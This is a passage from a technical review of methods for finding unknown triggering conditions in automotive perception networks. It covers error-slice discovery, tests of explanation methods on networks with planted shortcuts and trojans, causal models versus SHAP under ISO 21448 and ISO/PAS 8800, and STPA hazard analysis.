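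The overlap scores are a poor test of whether a method can find unlisted factors, because the comparison slices are defined only by listed attributes. DOMINO's group contains 64% of the network's errors, while the largest hat slice in the earlier table contains about 38%. "Vocalist" and "band" could indicate microphones or guitars, which were not on the list and might confuse the network as hats do. These are untested candidate conditions that the Systematic Weakness Detector could not have found.

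A plausible description can also be wrong. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people groups of images on which an object detector did badly. The participants described where they thought the detector would fail, and the researchers measured its accuracy on new images that fitted each description. Groups from DOMINO and a similar method led to more correct descriptions than random errors did. But different people often described the same group differently, and descriptions that fitted more of a group's images were no more likely to be correct. An engineer therefore has to test a description on new images, even if the group looks coherent.

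Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue in *CB-SLICE* that descriptions from a separate language model may not reflect how the tested network reaches its decisions. Their method groups errors by the network's concept predictions, but it works only with concept bottleneck models.

### GH-ESD: a language model writes the list

*GH-ESD* (Grounded Hypothesis-Driven Error Slice Discovery), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple (2025), tries to combine clear descriptions with a more open search. It generates possible conditions in two ways. A language model lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night", from a short description of the task. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, also describes regions in a sample of the data, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses.

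The vision-language model then checks every hypothesis against individual objects and error regions. Its input is the image, the region's coordinates and the hypothesis, and its output is yes or no. GH-ESD uses the probability of "yes" as a score between 0 and 1 and keeps a hypothesis if errors become more frequent as the score rises. For example, if "pedestrian in front of a low sun" describes a real weakness, the detector should miss a larger share of pedestrians scored 0.95 than of those scored 0.6.

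GH-ESD calculates this trend in a window that slides over the sorted scores, and uses only the steepest section. Since a window may contain as few as five regions, a hypothesis could pass by chance. But a stricter test based on rank correlation gave nearly the same overall result, with an F1 score of 0.78 instead of 0.77.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues also built a benchmark from more than 12,000 images, including 3,769 driving scenes. Three specialists examined the errors of several networks and defined 42 weak slices, half of them for object detection. The main measure is the share of a method's ten best matches for a slice that belong to that slice. GH-ESD averaged 0.73 on the detection slices, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, which uses a vision-language model to tag objects and then searches combinations of tags. The researchers did not test the Systematic Weakness Detector.

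The difference in the descriptions is larger. A language model judged that 74% of GH-ESD's 102 slices matched one that the specialists had defined, compared with 36% of HiBug2's 3,666. Whole sentences can express relations that separate tags cannot, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" or a dumpster that looks like a truck. This would be useful for triggering conditions, where it often matters whether the sun is behind the pedestrian or behind the car.

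The benchmark provides little evidence about whether a method can find unknown conditions. Before the tests, the researchers replaced every error outside the 42 slices with the correct answer, so a method gained nothing by finding a weakness that the specialists had missed. GH-ESD also relied mostly on the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses from this source alone scored 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those based on the images. GH-ESD has largely replaced the experts' list with a longer one from a language model. The longer list may still help by including factors that a particular team forgot.

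The researchers also used one of the slices, bicycles partly hidden by a person, to improve a bicycle detector. Ordinary additional training raised the detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score, from 27.2 to 28.6. Training that gave more weight to the slice raised it to 33.6, but that run also used a learning rate five times as high, so the weighting may not explain all of the difference.

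GH-ESD can only confirm a hypothesis if the test set contains enough examples. For instance, it could neither confirm nor reject the hypothesis about cars heavily hidden by trees because there were too few of them. The language model's prompt covers image quality and camera conditions, so the model might well generate a hypothesis about a dirty windscreen. If the cameras only recorded through clean glass, GH-ESD could not test that hypothesis until someone collected or generated suitable images.

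## A test of explanations when the cause is unknown

An engineer who has no recordings made through a salty windscreen might still hope to find a detector's weakness to salt by explaining the network itself. Checking whether this works on a real detector is hard, because nobody has a complete list of its weaknesses. Some researchers therefore plant a weakness in a network and test whether someone who doesn't know about it can find it using explanations.

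Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran such a test on networks that classify X-rays and photographs of dogs. These tasks are far from driving, but the test directly concerns whether people can notice a cause they weren't looking for.

### Planting a false clue

The networks estimated a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays, or recognised ten dog breeds. The researchers trained some of them on images in which one class carried an artefact. For example, they pasted the hospital tag "MGH" onto the hand X-rays of all children in the pre-puberty group. A network can then learn to recognise this group by the tag instead of the bones. The other artefacts were a pair of vertical stripes and a blurred background.

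Accuracy often does not reveal such a shortcut. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that the test images tend to contain the same false clue as the training images.

To confirm that a network depended on an artefact, Adebayo and colleagues took images that it had assigned to other classes, added the artefact and calculated

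spurious score = share of these images that the network now assigns to the artefact's class

If adding the tag changes the network's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 180 of 200 X-rays, the score is 0.9. A "dependent" network had to score above 0.85 and a "clean" one below 0.1 for every class and artefact.

The researchers tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Attribution.** Four gradient-based methods produced heatmaps.
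- **Concept activation.** A method called TCAV measures how strongly the score for a class responds to a concept vector. The user chooses the concepts, such as "wrist".
- **Ranking of training examples.** Influence functions estimate how much each training image affected the network's result for a given test image.

### Heatmaps with and without the artefact

The researchers compared heatmaps using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They call 0.2–0.4 weak, 0.5–0.7 moderate and more than 0.75 high. The ranges below cover all four attribution methods and all three tasks.

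| Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high value | Tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependent network on images with the artefact; ideal map marking only the artefact | The heatmap finds a known artefact | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Dependent and clean networks on images without the artefact | Nothing alerts a user who has no image of the artefact | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| Dependent and clean networks on images with the artefact | False alarms are likely | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |
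| Clean network on images with the artefact; ideal map | The heatmap marks an artefact that the network ignores | 0.41–0.81 | Not given |

The first row shows that heatmaps can confirm a dependence on the tag if the user already suspects it. They did much worse with the blur. The size of this difference is uncertain because an appendix table gives 0.49–0.92 for blur on hand X-rays, labelled with an undefined abbreviation that appears to refer to the same comparison.

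A more basic problem, shown in the last row, is that a bright patch over the tag in the simplest gradient heatmaps gave almost no indication of whether the network used the tag. On the dog photographs, these heatmaps had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal map when the network depended on the tag and 0.76 when it did not.

The second row is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. Three of the four methods scored only 0.32–0.42 for the tag, so the heatmaps of dependent and clean networks looked different. But the heatmaps of two clean networks trained from different random starting values might differ just as much, and none of the four measures compares them.

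TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It revealed the dependence on the tag and the stripes when the researchers entered these as concepts, but it missed the blur even when they entered that too. When they tested only parts of the hand, they found no significant difference between dependent and clean networks. A user who never thinks of the tag would therefore not learn of it from the score for "wrist".

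Ranking the training examples worked for all three artefacts, including the blur. When a network relied on the tag, the most influential training images for a tagged X-ray also tended to have tags. But the user has to choose a tagged X-ray and then notice what the images share.

The researchers also tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and groups them into concepts without a predefined list. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

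### Would users reject the network?

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people whether they would recommend using a network that identifies dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible false clues but not the other. The table shows the median ratings.

| Information shown | Clean network, no warning | Clean network, warning | Dependent network, no warning | Dependent network, warning |
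|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group clearly rejected the dependent network without a warning, and only the group that saw concept scores clearly rejected it after being warned. The explanations still helped somewhat. Unwarned participants who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the dependent network one point below the clean one, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. But a safety engineer needs to know the cause, and a rating of 3 is only evidence that participants had doubts.

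### From a blurred background to fog

These results do not apply directly to triggering conditions. The networks had learned to use the artefact as evidence for a class, whereas low sun usually hides the features a detector relies on. A closer driving equivalent is a pedestrian detector that relies on zebra crossings.

The artefacts were also local. Even the blur left the main object sharp, so the researchers could draw an ideal map for it. Fog or an even film of salt changes the whole image, and HUDD's heatmaps also seemed to work poorly with that kind of change. Heatmaps will probably do no better with these conditions than with the blur, but the experiment did not include them. Glare is an intermediate case because it brightens the area around the sun and lowers contrast elsewhere.

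Adebayo and colleagues call the blur "non-visible" because people hardly notice it. Dense fog is easy to see in a photograph, so an engineer looking through a detector's errors would probably notice it without a heatmap. Thin haze or a slightly dirty lens is more like the blur.

An odd object, such as a mattress on the road, occupies one part of the image, as the tag does. A heatmap might well highlight it if the test set contains such an image. But the false alarms suggest that a heatmap might also highlight a mattress that has no effect on the detector.

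A detector may also fail in low sun because its training images contained none. Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested a similar case. Their 24 abnormal image classifiers included three that had never seen a certain class, such as backpacks, and one trained on photographs with blurred faces. They compared each classifier with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting values:

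anomaly score = (average distance from the abnormal network's visualisations to the normal ones) / (average distance among the normal ones)

This provides the baseline that the earlier comparison lacked. A method counted as detecting an abnormal network if that network's average score over 50 images was higher than every normal network's. The five methods, four of them attribution methods, detected most of the networks whose training had clearly lowered their accuracy. None detected the missing classes or the blurred faces.

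The 50 images were a random sample from 1,000 classes, so they probably included no backpacks. This is like inspecting a detector in ordinary daylight to find out how well it works in low sun. Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the scores were higher for the affected images than for others. Guessing would rank the affected image higher in 50% of comparisons, and the attribution methods did so in 76–87% for blurred faces and 40–81% for missing classes.

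### A classifier instead of a human reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They first showed that the similarity measures barely distinguished ideal heatmaps from noise. On images without the artefact, artificial heatmaps of pure noise gave a similarity of 0.996 between dependent and clean networks. Ideal heatmaps, designed to differ between the two, gave 0.991.

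They then replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each artefact, they trained 100 dependent and 100 clean networks. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, labelled dependent or clean, and tested whether it could sort explanations from the remaining 60 networks.

In theory, the average loss of a perfect classifier, measured in bits, is

loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. Because real classifiers fell short of this ideal, the researchers used accuracy as their score, with 0.5 equal to guessing.

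The networks classified simple 2D shapes (dSprites) or rendered 3D shapes (3dshapes). Two of the three artefacts were local (a small square and a stripe), and the third was noise added to every pixel.

| Explanation | Flat shapes, local artefacts | Flat shapes, noise | Solid shapes, local artefacts | Solid shapes, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 0.80–0.83 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Influential training images | 0.88–0.89 | 0.80 | 0.68–0.87 | 0.70 |
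| Extracted concepts | 0.71–0.72 | 0.74 | 0.60–0.72 | 0.57 |

Heatmaps can therefore contain information about a dependence that involves the whole image. For the solid shapes, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even on heatmaps of artefact-free images from unaffected classes. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign in these heatmaps that would help a person.

The result depends on the classifier's training data. The researchers trained it on 140 labelled networks and tested it on the same artefact it had learned to detect. To use it for salt on the windscreen, an engineer would first have to train dozens of detectors with that weakness and dozens without it, which requires knowing about the salt. A classifier trained on squares and stripes might also recognise a dependence on noise, but the paper reports no such test. Even if the classifier could do this, it would only output "dependent"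 or "clean", without describing the cause.

The two papers are therefore compatible. Explanations can contain traces of an unknown dependence, but neither paper gives engineers a way to derive a triggering condition from those traces.

### Twelve planted faults

Security researchers use the word "trojan" for a fault that makes a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger appears. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in an image classifier, four of each type:

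| Trigger | Example | How often it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A clownfish makes the network answer "albatross" | 92–98% |
| Style of the whole image | The texture of elephant skin leads to "ice cream" | 82–100% |
| Object that occurs naturally in the scene | A fork leads to "cicada" | 31–43% |

They first gave 16 attribution methods images that contained the patches and measured how well each heatmap matched the patch's position. They compared the methods with a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image, consistently beat the edge detector, though five other methods did slightly better than it on average. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which HUDD uses, was not among them. HUDD only compares heatmaps with each other, so it may not need precise positions, but the result is a reason not to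 read such maps pixel by pixel.

Feature synthesis doesn't need images of the trigger, because it creates new images that push the network towards a chosen answer to try to reveal the trigger. Casper and colleagues showed the output of nine such methods to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and no single method helped people succeed more than half the time. None worked for the style triggers, although those triggers were among the most effective.

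Of the three types, style triggers are the most like fog or a dirty lens because they alter the whole image. The comparison is loose, since an elephant-skin style is much stranger than fog and probably harder to recognise. The researchers also expect the planted faults to be easier to find than ordinary ones because they are strong associations.

One synthesis method, SNAFUE, searches real image patches instead of generating artificial ones. In an experiment on how a car might overlook a pedestrian, SNAFUE searched for patches that make a classifier mistake clothing for traffic objects, such as a trench coat for a street sign. Only one of the 1,000 selected patches fooled the classifier on at least half of the images. But for 87 of the 100 pairs of clothing and traffic objects, at least one patch fooled it at least once.

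*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition that included four natural triggers the organisers kept secret. Two of the five entries identified all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). This is good evidence that tools can reveal an unlisted local object. However, the competitors knew that the faults existed and, judging from the published table, knew which wrong answer each one produced.

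Both successful methods could also compare the faulty network with a clean one. *TextCAVs* (2024), for example, turns words into concept vectors and can look for words that only the faulty network is sensitive to. Nobody has a pedestrian detector known to be free of weaknesses, but an engineer could compare an updated detector with its previous version to look for weaknesses the update introduced. Style triggers remained hard to find in the competition too.

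### Recent tests and a pedestrian detector

Newer tests give mixed results. *Hide and Seek* (2026) increased the share of training images containing a planted shortcut from none to all in 11 steps. Scores for the real concepts should fall as a network switches to the shortcut, but for one concept method on celebrity portraits they tended to rise (the correlation with the expected trend was −0.84).

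*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) traces errors to regions of training images. In its test, the researchers added a patch to pictures of dogs and then examined pictures of ships with the same patch, so they already knew where to look.

Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, had more success with sound. Their method collects concepts that recur across many explanations, and a person then judges them. It reliably exposed planted shortcuts, such as a network's use of laughter to recognise applause. People could therefore find a shortcut without naming it in advance, but a sound event has a clear start and end, unlike fog in an image.

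A different approach is to use a language model to run experiments on the network. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, which proposes features that might affect a network's score and generates or edits images to test them. It then checks its conclusion on ten new images that should score high and ten that should score low. If the scores don't fit, it revises the conclusion and tests it again. SAIA needs no access to the network's internals, so it is closer to automated testing than to attribution.

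Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with planted dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores away from beaches. SAIA's descriptions predicted the models' behaviour better than simpler agents' descriptions did. In a separate test, SAIA identified both features in four of five models that required both, but in only one of five for which either was enough. The result for models that required both is encouraging for finding unlisted combinations such as low sun and a wet road.

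SAIA also found that YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. On generated images, the average pedestrian score was 0.54 with a crosswalk and 0.33 without. On real photographs, it was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without. "Pedestrian away from a marked crossing" is therefore a well-supported candidate condition, and SAIA found it without being given a list that contained it. The real photographs with and without crosswalks may also differ in other ways, such as pedestrian size, so they do not prove that the crosswalk is the cause.

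None of the 130 planted dependencies involved weather, light or blur, although SAIA's instructions suggest examining lighting and image quality. A language model generates SAIA's hypotheses, and SAIA did worse on dependencies that contradict common associations, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly to aprons worn by men. SAIA is also limited by how realistically its image generator can depict rare conditions.

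## A 2026 comparison of explanation types with the text of the standards

A finding such as "the detector relies on crosswalks" eventually has to go into a safety argument, where an assessor compares it with the standards' requirements. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) examined whether common types of explanation have the right form for this. They considered only the kind of output each method produces, not how well the method works. For example, a ranking of features, however accurate, has no arrows leading from a condition to a hazard.

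The researchers, who all work for NVIDIA, derived 19 criteria from ISO 21448, ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS, a University of York guide on safety arguments for machine learning. They scored six types of explanation against these criteria and then tried three of the types on an NVIDIA driving model.

### A ranking without arrows

Their main example is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the most frequent method in a review of 84 papers on explainable AI for driving. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced it as a way to give each feature an importance value for one prediction. SHAP takes the difference between this prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. It adds the features one at a time, and feature i receives

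φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(T and i) − v(T) ]

where T is the set of features added before i, and v is the expected output when only the features in brackets are known.

Suppose a detector misses every pedestrian in low sun and no others. Half of the images show low sun, and the same half show long shadows, which the detector ignores. For an image with low sun, the output is 1 (a miss) and the average output is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 among the features.

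The result depends on how v fills in the unknown features. One version draws their values from images that share the known features. Long shadows then raise the expected output from 0.5 to 1, because they always come with low sun. They contribute 0.5 if SHAP adds them first and nothing if it adds them second, so they receive the average, 0.25, the same as the sun. Another version draws the unknown values from all images. The shadows then receive 0 and the sun receives the full 0.5.

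Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, recommend the version of SHAP that assigns zero attribution to the shadows. They show that it corresponds to an intervention on the model's inputs that sets the chosen features and lets the rest vary as usual. SHAP can therefore provide causal information about the model, but not about the world outside it, such as whether the sun caused the shadows. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes a variant that accounts for such relationships, but it still produces only one number per feature.

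### Seeing, doing and imagining

A structural causal model does have arrows. It consists of a graph and one equation for each variable, which calculates the variable from its direct causes and an outside influence U (*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) gives the formal definition). A simple model of the pedestrian in front of a low sun might be:

contrast = f(sun height, U₁)

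miss = g(contrast, clothing, U₂)

braking = h(miss, U₃)

The graph has arrows from sun height to contrast, from contrast and clothing to the missed detection, and from the missed detection to braking. An engineer can set the sun height in the first equation and calculate the effect on braking.

This answers a different question from a comparison of recordings made in low and high sun. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal question, set out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018):

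| Level | Activity | Question about the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Seeing | How often does it miss pedestrians in recordings with low sun? |
| Intervention | Doing | How often would it miss them if someone lowered the sun and changed nothing else? |
| Counterfactual | Imagining | Would it have found this missed pedestrian if the sun had been higher? |

Pearl writes the first quantity as P(miss | low sun) and the second as P(miss | do(low sun)). They can differ considerably. Suppose 80% of pedestrians in low sun wear dark coats, compared with 20% in other light, and the detector has these miss rates:

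| | Dark coat | Pale coat |
|---|---|---|
| Low sun | 10% | 5% |
| Other light | 9% | 4% |

In the recordings, the miss rate is 0.8 · 10% + 0.2 · 5% = 9% in low sun and 0.2 · 9% + 0.8 · 4% = 5% in other light, a difference of four percentage points. Lowering the sun on the same pedestrians adds only one point, and the other three come from the different mix of coats.

Priyadershi and colleagues use this hierarchy to argue that SHAP and heatmaps belong at the level of association, and that no amount of engineering will make it possible to answer questions about interventions with them. For SHAP, this is too simple, given what Janzing and colleagues showed about interventions on a model's inputs. But an engineer still cannot use SHAP to find out what lowering the sun would do to the whole scene.

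### Four criteria for hazard identification

The 19 criteria cover seven stages of development. Four of them concern hazard identification, the stage that includes the search for triggering conditions:

| Criterion | Example for low sun | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| H1: directed chain of causes and effects | Low sun → poor contrast → missed pedestrian → no braking | AMLAS, ISO/PAS 8800 |
| H2: size of the effect | Low sun raises the miss rate by one percentage point | ISO 21448 (Clause 6), ISO/PAS 8800 |
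| H3: control of confounding | The figure excludes the effect of dark coats | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| H4: list of triggering conditions | Low sun, fog, heavy rain | ISO 21448 (Clause 7) |

A type of explanation scores 2 if its output inherently contains what the criterion requires, 1 if it does so partly, and 0 if it cannot. On H1, structural causal models score 2 and SHAP scores 0. Counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, score 1 because each implies only one path.

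Structural causal models score 2 on all four criteria, for a total of 8. The best score without a causal method is 3, for counterfactual explanations. The gap is therefore

(8 − 3) / 8 = 62.5%

Priyadershi and colleagues call causal methods necessary wherever this gap is at least 30%. Data management and incident investigation also meet that threshold, with gaps of 50% each. Causal methods have no advantage at the other four stages. Across all 19 criteria, the structural causal model never scores 0, while SHAP scores 0 on nine and Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method, on 14.

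Only H4 comes from Clause 7, and methods score on it by listing triggering conditions rather than by discovering missing ones. A structural causal model gets full marks, but its graph contains only the variables that somebody has recorded. If nobody records the state of the windscreen, the graph cannot show a film of salt as a cause. The comparison also leaves out error clustering, simulator rules and searches for weak slices. SEDE's rules, for example, have no causal arrows, but each rule names a condition, and SEDE's developers measured the error rate for each one.

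### What the standards mean by a cause

The researchers applied their own rubric, and they plan to have two or three outside raters repeat the scoring. They also found that lowering one of the causal model's scores by a point would reduce the gap for hazard identification to 50% without changing the verdict. But if raters gave counterfactual explanations three more points, the gap would be (8 − 6) / 8 = 25%, which is below the threshold.

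A different reading of the word "cause" could easily change several scores. ISO/PAS 8800 describes a chain of causes and effects much like the one in ISO 21448. Priyadershi and colleagues take this to require evidence about interventions in Pearl's sense, and they acknowledge that other readings would favour causal methods less. Engineers often use "cause" more loosely, to mean a well-reasoned account of how one event leads to another. On that reading, a safety team could write out the chain and support each link with different evidence, so no single explanation would have to contain the entire chain. A simulator test might support the link from low sun to the missed pedestrian, and a test of the whole vehicle might support the link from the missed pedestrian to the failure to brake.

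The text of ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives some support to both readings. Its introduction proposes "a causal model" of where functional insufficiencies come from. The introduction also puts hazard analysis and risk analysis outside the document's scope, although H1, H2 and H3 all cite the document for hazard identification. This discrepancy is partly about labels, since the document does require a safety analysis of the AI system itself.

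H3 has the weakest basis. The researchers derived it from a table that lists causal Bayesian networks (causal graphs with probabilities) among several analysis techniques, but listing a technique does not make its advantages a requirement. The document's August 2024 draft from ISO also covers heatmaps, including "Attention or saliency maps" in an annex of possible development measures.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, shows how a developer might apply the specification without a causal model. Hawkins, who also co-wrote AMLAS, prepared this example of a traffic-sign detector for the British standards body BSI. The example starts with a list of conditions, including rain, fog and the angle of glare. The developers count the images for each condition, find too few with heavy rain, and add synthetic ones. They later add increasing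 amounts of haze to test images to find when the detector falls below its required accuracy.

This is evidence against the verdict on data management, because counting images was enough to find a gap in the dataset. It is less relevant to hazard identification, since Hawkins states that the example doesn't address every requirement, and it has no section on safety analysis.

### Seven perturbations on 1,996 clips

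For the practical test, Priyadershi and colleagues used a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and returns a planned path for the car and a reason in words, such as that the vehicle ahead is braking. They applied seven perturbations at several strengths to 1,996 clips of real driving. Including the unaltered clips, this gave 79,840 cases, or 40 per clip.

The researchers applied SHAP to a separate model rather than to the driving model itself. They fitted this separate model to predict how far the planned path deviated, based on features such as the shape of the path and the strength of each perturbation. It accounted for only about 12% of the variation in new cases, so a poor ranking may reflect the fitted model's weakness as much as SHAP's.

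The researchers looked in particular at "silent failures", where the end of the path moved by more than a metre but the stated reason stayed the same. SHAP ranked the active perturbation among its top five features in 52.9% of the matched silent failures. The features already included the strength of each perturbation, so SHAP only had to rank a known condition highly, not discover an unknown one.

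The structural causal model used the same kind of record. The researchers learned its arrows from the data with two algorithms, PC and GES. PC starts with links between all the variables and removes a link if a statistical test finds no clear dependence between the two variables after accounting for others. The threshold α determines how strong the evidence must be to keep a link, with lower values being stricter. They repeated this on ten random splits of the clips and compared the results with a plain comparison of perturbed and unaltered clips:

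| Perturbation | Causal model, α = 0.01 | Causal model, α = 0.05 | Plain comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Found | Found | Found |
| Darkness | Found | Found | Found |
| Noise | Found | Found | Found |
| Fog | Missed | Found | Found |
| Motion blur | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Rain | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Sensor occlusion | Missed | Missed | Found |

The causal model found three of the seven perturbations at the strict threshold and four at the usual one. Loosening α to 0.10 revealed no more. The other three do affect the path, but this test has difficulty detecting them because their effects are smaller and at least 92% of the entries in their columns are zero. A causal model missing these arrows would still get full marks on all four hazard-identification criteria, because the rubric does not score accuracy. The researchers accept that having the right form is necessary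 but not sufficient.

Priyadershi and colleagues also tried to identify the perturbation from downstream signals alone. This is the closest their study comes to a search for an unknown triggering condition, since an engineer investigating an incident has no label for the cause. The diagnosis was right in 30.4% of cases, while always naming the most common perturbation would have been right in 30.8%. They call this the central open challenge.

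### Brightness in eighth place

One silent failure illustrates the difficulty. The car was approaching a stop signal at low speed in images that the researchers had brightened. Its planned path deviated by 32.37 m, while three quarters of the perturbed cases stayed below 14.76 m. These figures probably overstate how far the car would have strayed. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, calculates deviation by combining the differences at all 64 points of the path. If the later study uses the same formula, 32.37 m corresponds to a typical difference of about 4 m per point.

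SHAP ranked brightness eighth, behind seven features that described the path's shape or the traffic situation, so an engineer who looked only at the top five would have missed it. The causal model did no better on its own. It had access to the perturbation in the recorded data, but the anomaly it had learned to detect pointed to a later variable, which was a symptom rather than the cause. The driving model's stated reason did not change, which is a condition for a failure to count as silent.

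Stated reasons have some value as a warning in other cases. Among the quarter of perturbed cases with the largest deviations, part of the stated reason changed in 48.4%. However, a changed reason doesn't identify the triggering condition, and there was no warning in roughly the other half.

### When a plain comparison is an experiment

Priyadershi and colleagues treat the plain comparison as a correlational method that happened to outperform a causal one. But they applied the perturbations themselves, to the same clips that they also tested unaltered. What they measured is therefore

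effect = E[deviation | do(perturb)] − E[deviation | do(leave unaltered)]

where E is the average. According to *From Probability to Counterfactuals* (2024), Pearl's do-operator models an experiment such as a randomised trial, and this comparison is such an experiment. The traffic, the road and the pedestrians' clothing are the same on both sides, so none of them can explain the difference. In the earlier study, Priyadershi and Frtunikj even reset the random seed before each run to rule out chance differences in the model's output. The plain comparison thus provides direct evidence about interventions, and it is more reliable here than arrows inferred from a table.

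A learned causal model would be more useful for recordings of ordinary driving, where nobody can repeat a scene with the sun higher. The model could adjust for the dark coats if someone had recorded them.

The experiment shows the effects of the perturbations, which may differ from the effects of the real conditions they represent. In the earlier study, Priyadershi and Frtunikj represented sun glare by making every pixel 1.6 times as bright, a rough substitute for a low sun. They also altered each frame independently, and the car's movements did not affect later images, so errors could not build up as they might on the road.

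Testing a whole driving model for SOTIF examines its planned path, which is closer to hazardous behaviour than a missing bounding box in one image is. But a deviation in the path isn't necessarily dangerous, since a car that slows down in fog also departs from its clear-weather plan. A deviation also doesn't show whether the model overlooked a pedestrian or saw the pedestrian and planned badly, so the results do not transfer directly to a detector. *When and How Severely* (2026), which tests another NVIDIA-developed driving model of this type, Alpamayo R1, notes that automotive safety standards do not yet cover such planners.

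Priyadershi and colleagues concede that methods without the required form can still be useful for screening. Attribution can suggest candidate conditions and help engineers decide what to investigate first, as long as nobody presents it as the main causal evidence. A simulator test could then confirm or reject each candidate. However, SHAP can only suggest features already in its table. A heatmap covers the whole image and might highlight something nobody had recorded, but the pilot did not test this because Grad-CAM does not work with the driving model's architecture.

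## Scenario search and expert analysis

Safety engineers can look for triggering conditions without examining the inside of a network. Experts can reason back from a hazard to the conditions that might cause it, or a program can vary scenes in a simulator until the vehicle does something dangerous.

### From a hazard back to the low sun

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats accidents as failures of control. For example, a controller may fail to send a brake command because it has wrong information about the road. ISO 21448 names STPA as one way to identify triggering conditions, and Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, applied it to a driverless car in five steps:

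1. They chose one hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian, and two behaviours that would cause it. The car might fail to stop for someone in its lane, or steer out of its lane towards someone.
2. They drew a diagram of the car's sensors, controllers and actuators, with arrows for commands and feedback.
3. For each command, they considered what happens if the controller does not give it, gives it wrongly, gives it too early or too late, or gives it for too long or too short a time. This produced 14 unsafe control actions, such as a missing brake command. They set aside two that involved human remote operators.
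4. They described how the other 12 could come about, which gave 103 loss scenarios. Only 55 of these were relevant to SOTIF. Many of the rest involved broken control units or communication networks.
5. For each of the 55, they looked for conditions in the car's surroundings that could be responsible.

In one scenario, the car reacts too late to a pedestrian because its perception system supplies wrong information. The researchers listed low sun as a possible triggering condition. The functional insufficiency linking the two is that the perception system may not be robust enough to cope when the sun dazzles the sensors.

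Graubohm and colleagues ended up with 18 conditions, some linked to more than 40 scenarios. The number of conditions depends on how finely one divides the weather. ISO 21448 lists rain, sleet, hail and several other kinds of weather separately, while Graubohm and colleagues used broad entries such as "rainfall", "wet road" and "dirty vehicle". A film of salt on the windscreen would come under "dirty vehicle", so expert analysis can at least narrow the search for it. But a test engineer would still have to work out what kind of dirt matters, where on the glass it has to be and whether the sun has to shine on it.

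Graubohm and colleagues disagree with other researchers' criticism that STPA is unguided brainstorming, because the analysts look for causes of specific scenarios. This is a good defence of the third and fourth steps, but in the fifth, someone who knows that low sun dazzles cameras still has to think of it. If the team overlooks a hazardous behaviour at the start, it also misses every condition that would have followed from that behaviour. Graubohm and colleagues leave open how to check whether an analysis is thorough enough and how well the method scales.

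### Combining conditions with an ontology

An ontology is a structured vocabulary that defines the kinds of things in a domain and how they can relate. In *An Ontology-based Method to Identify Triggering Conditions for Perception Insufficiency*, Xing, Jia and colleagues (2022) use one to build triggering conditions from three parts: a source in the environment, the stage of perception it affects and the resulting effect. For example, dense fog interferes with light on its way to the camera, so the image loses contrast, a pedestrian's features disappear and the detector misses the person.

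In other cases, the image is good but the object itself is hard to recognise. The researchers cite a 2016 Tesla crash in which the camera system did not recognise a white trailer against a bright sky.

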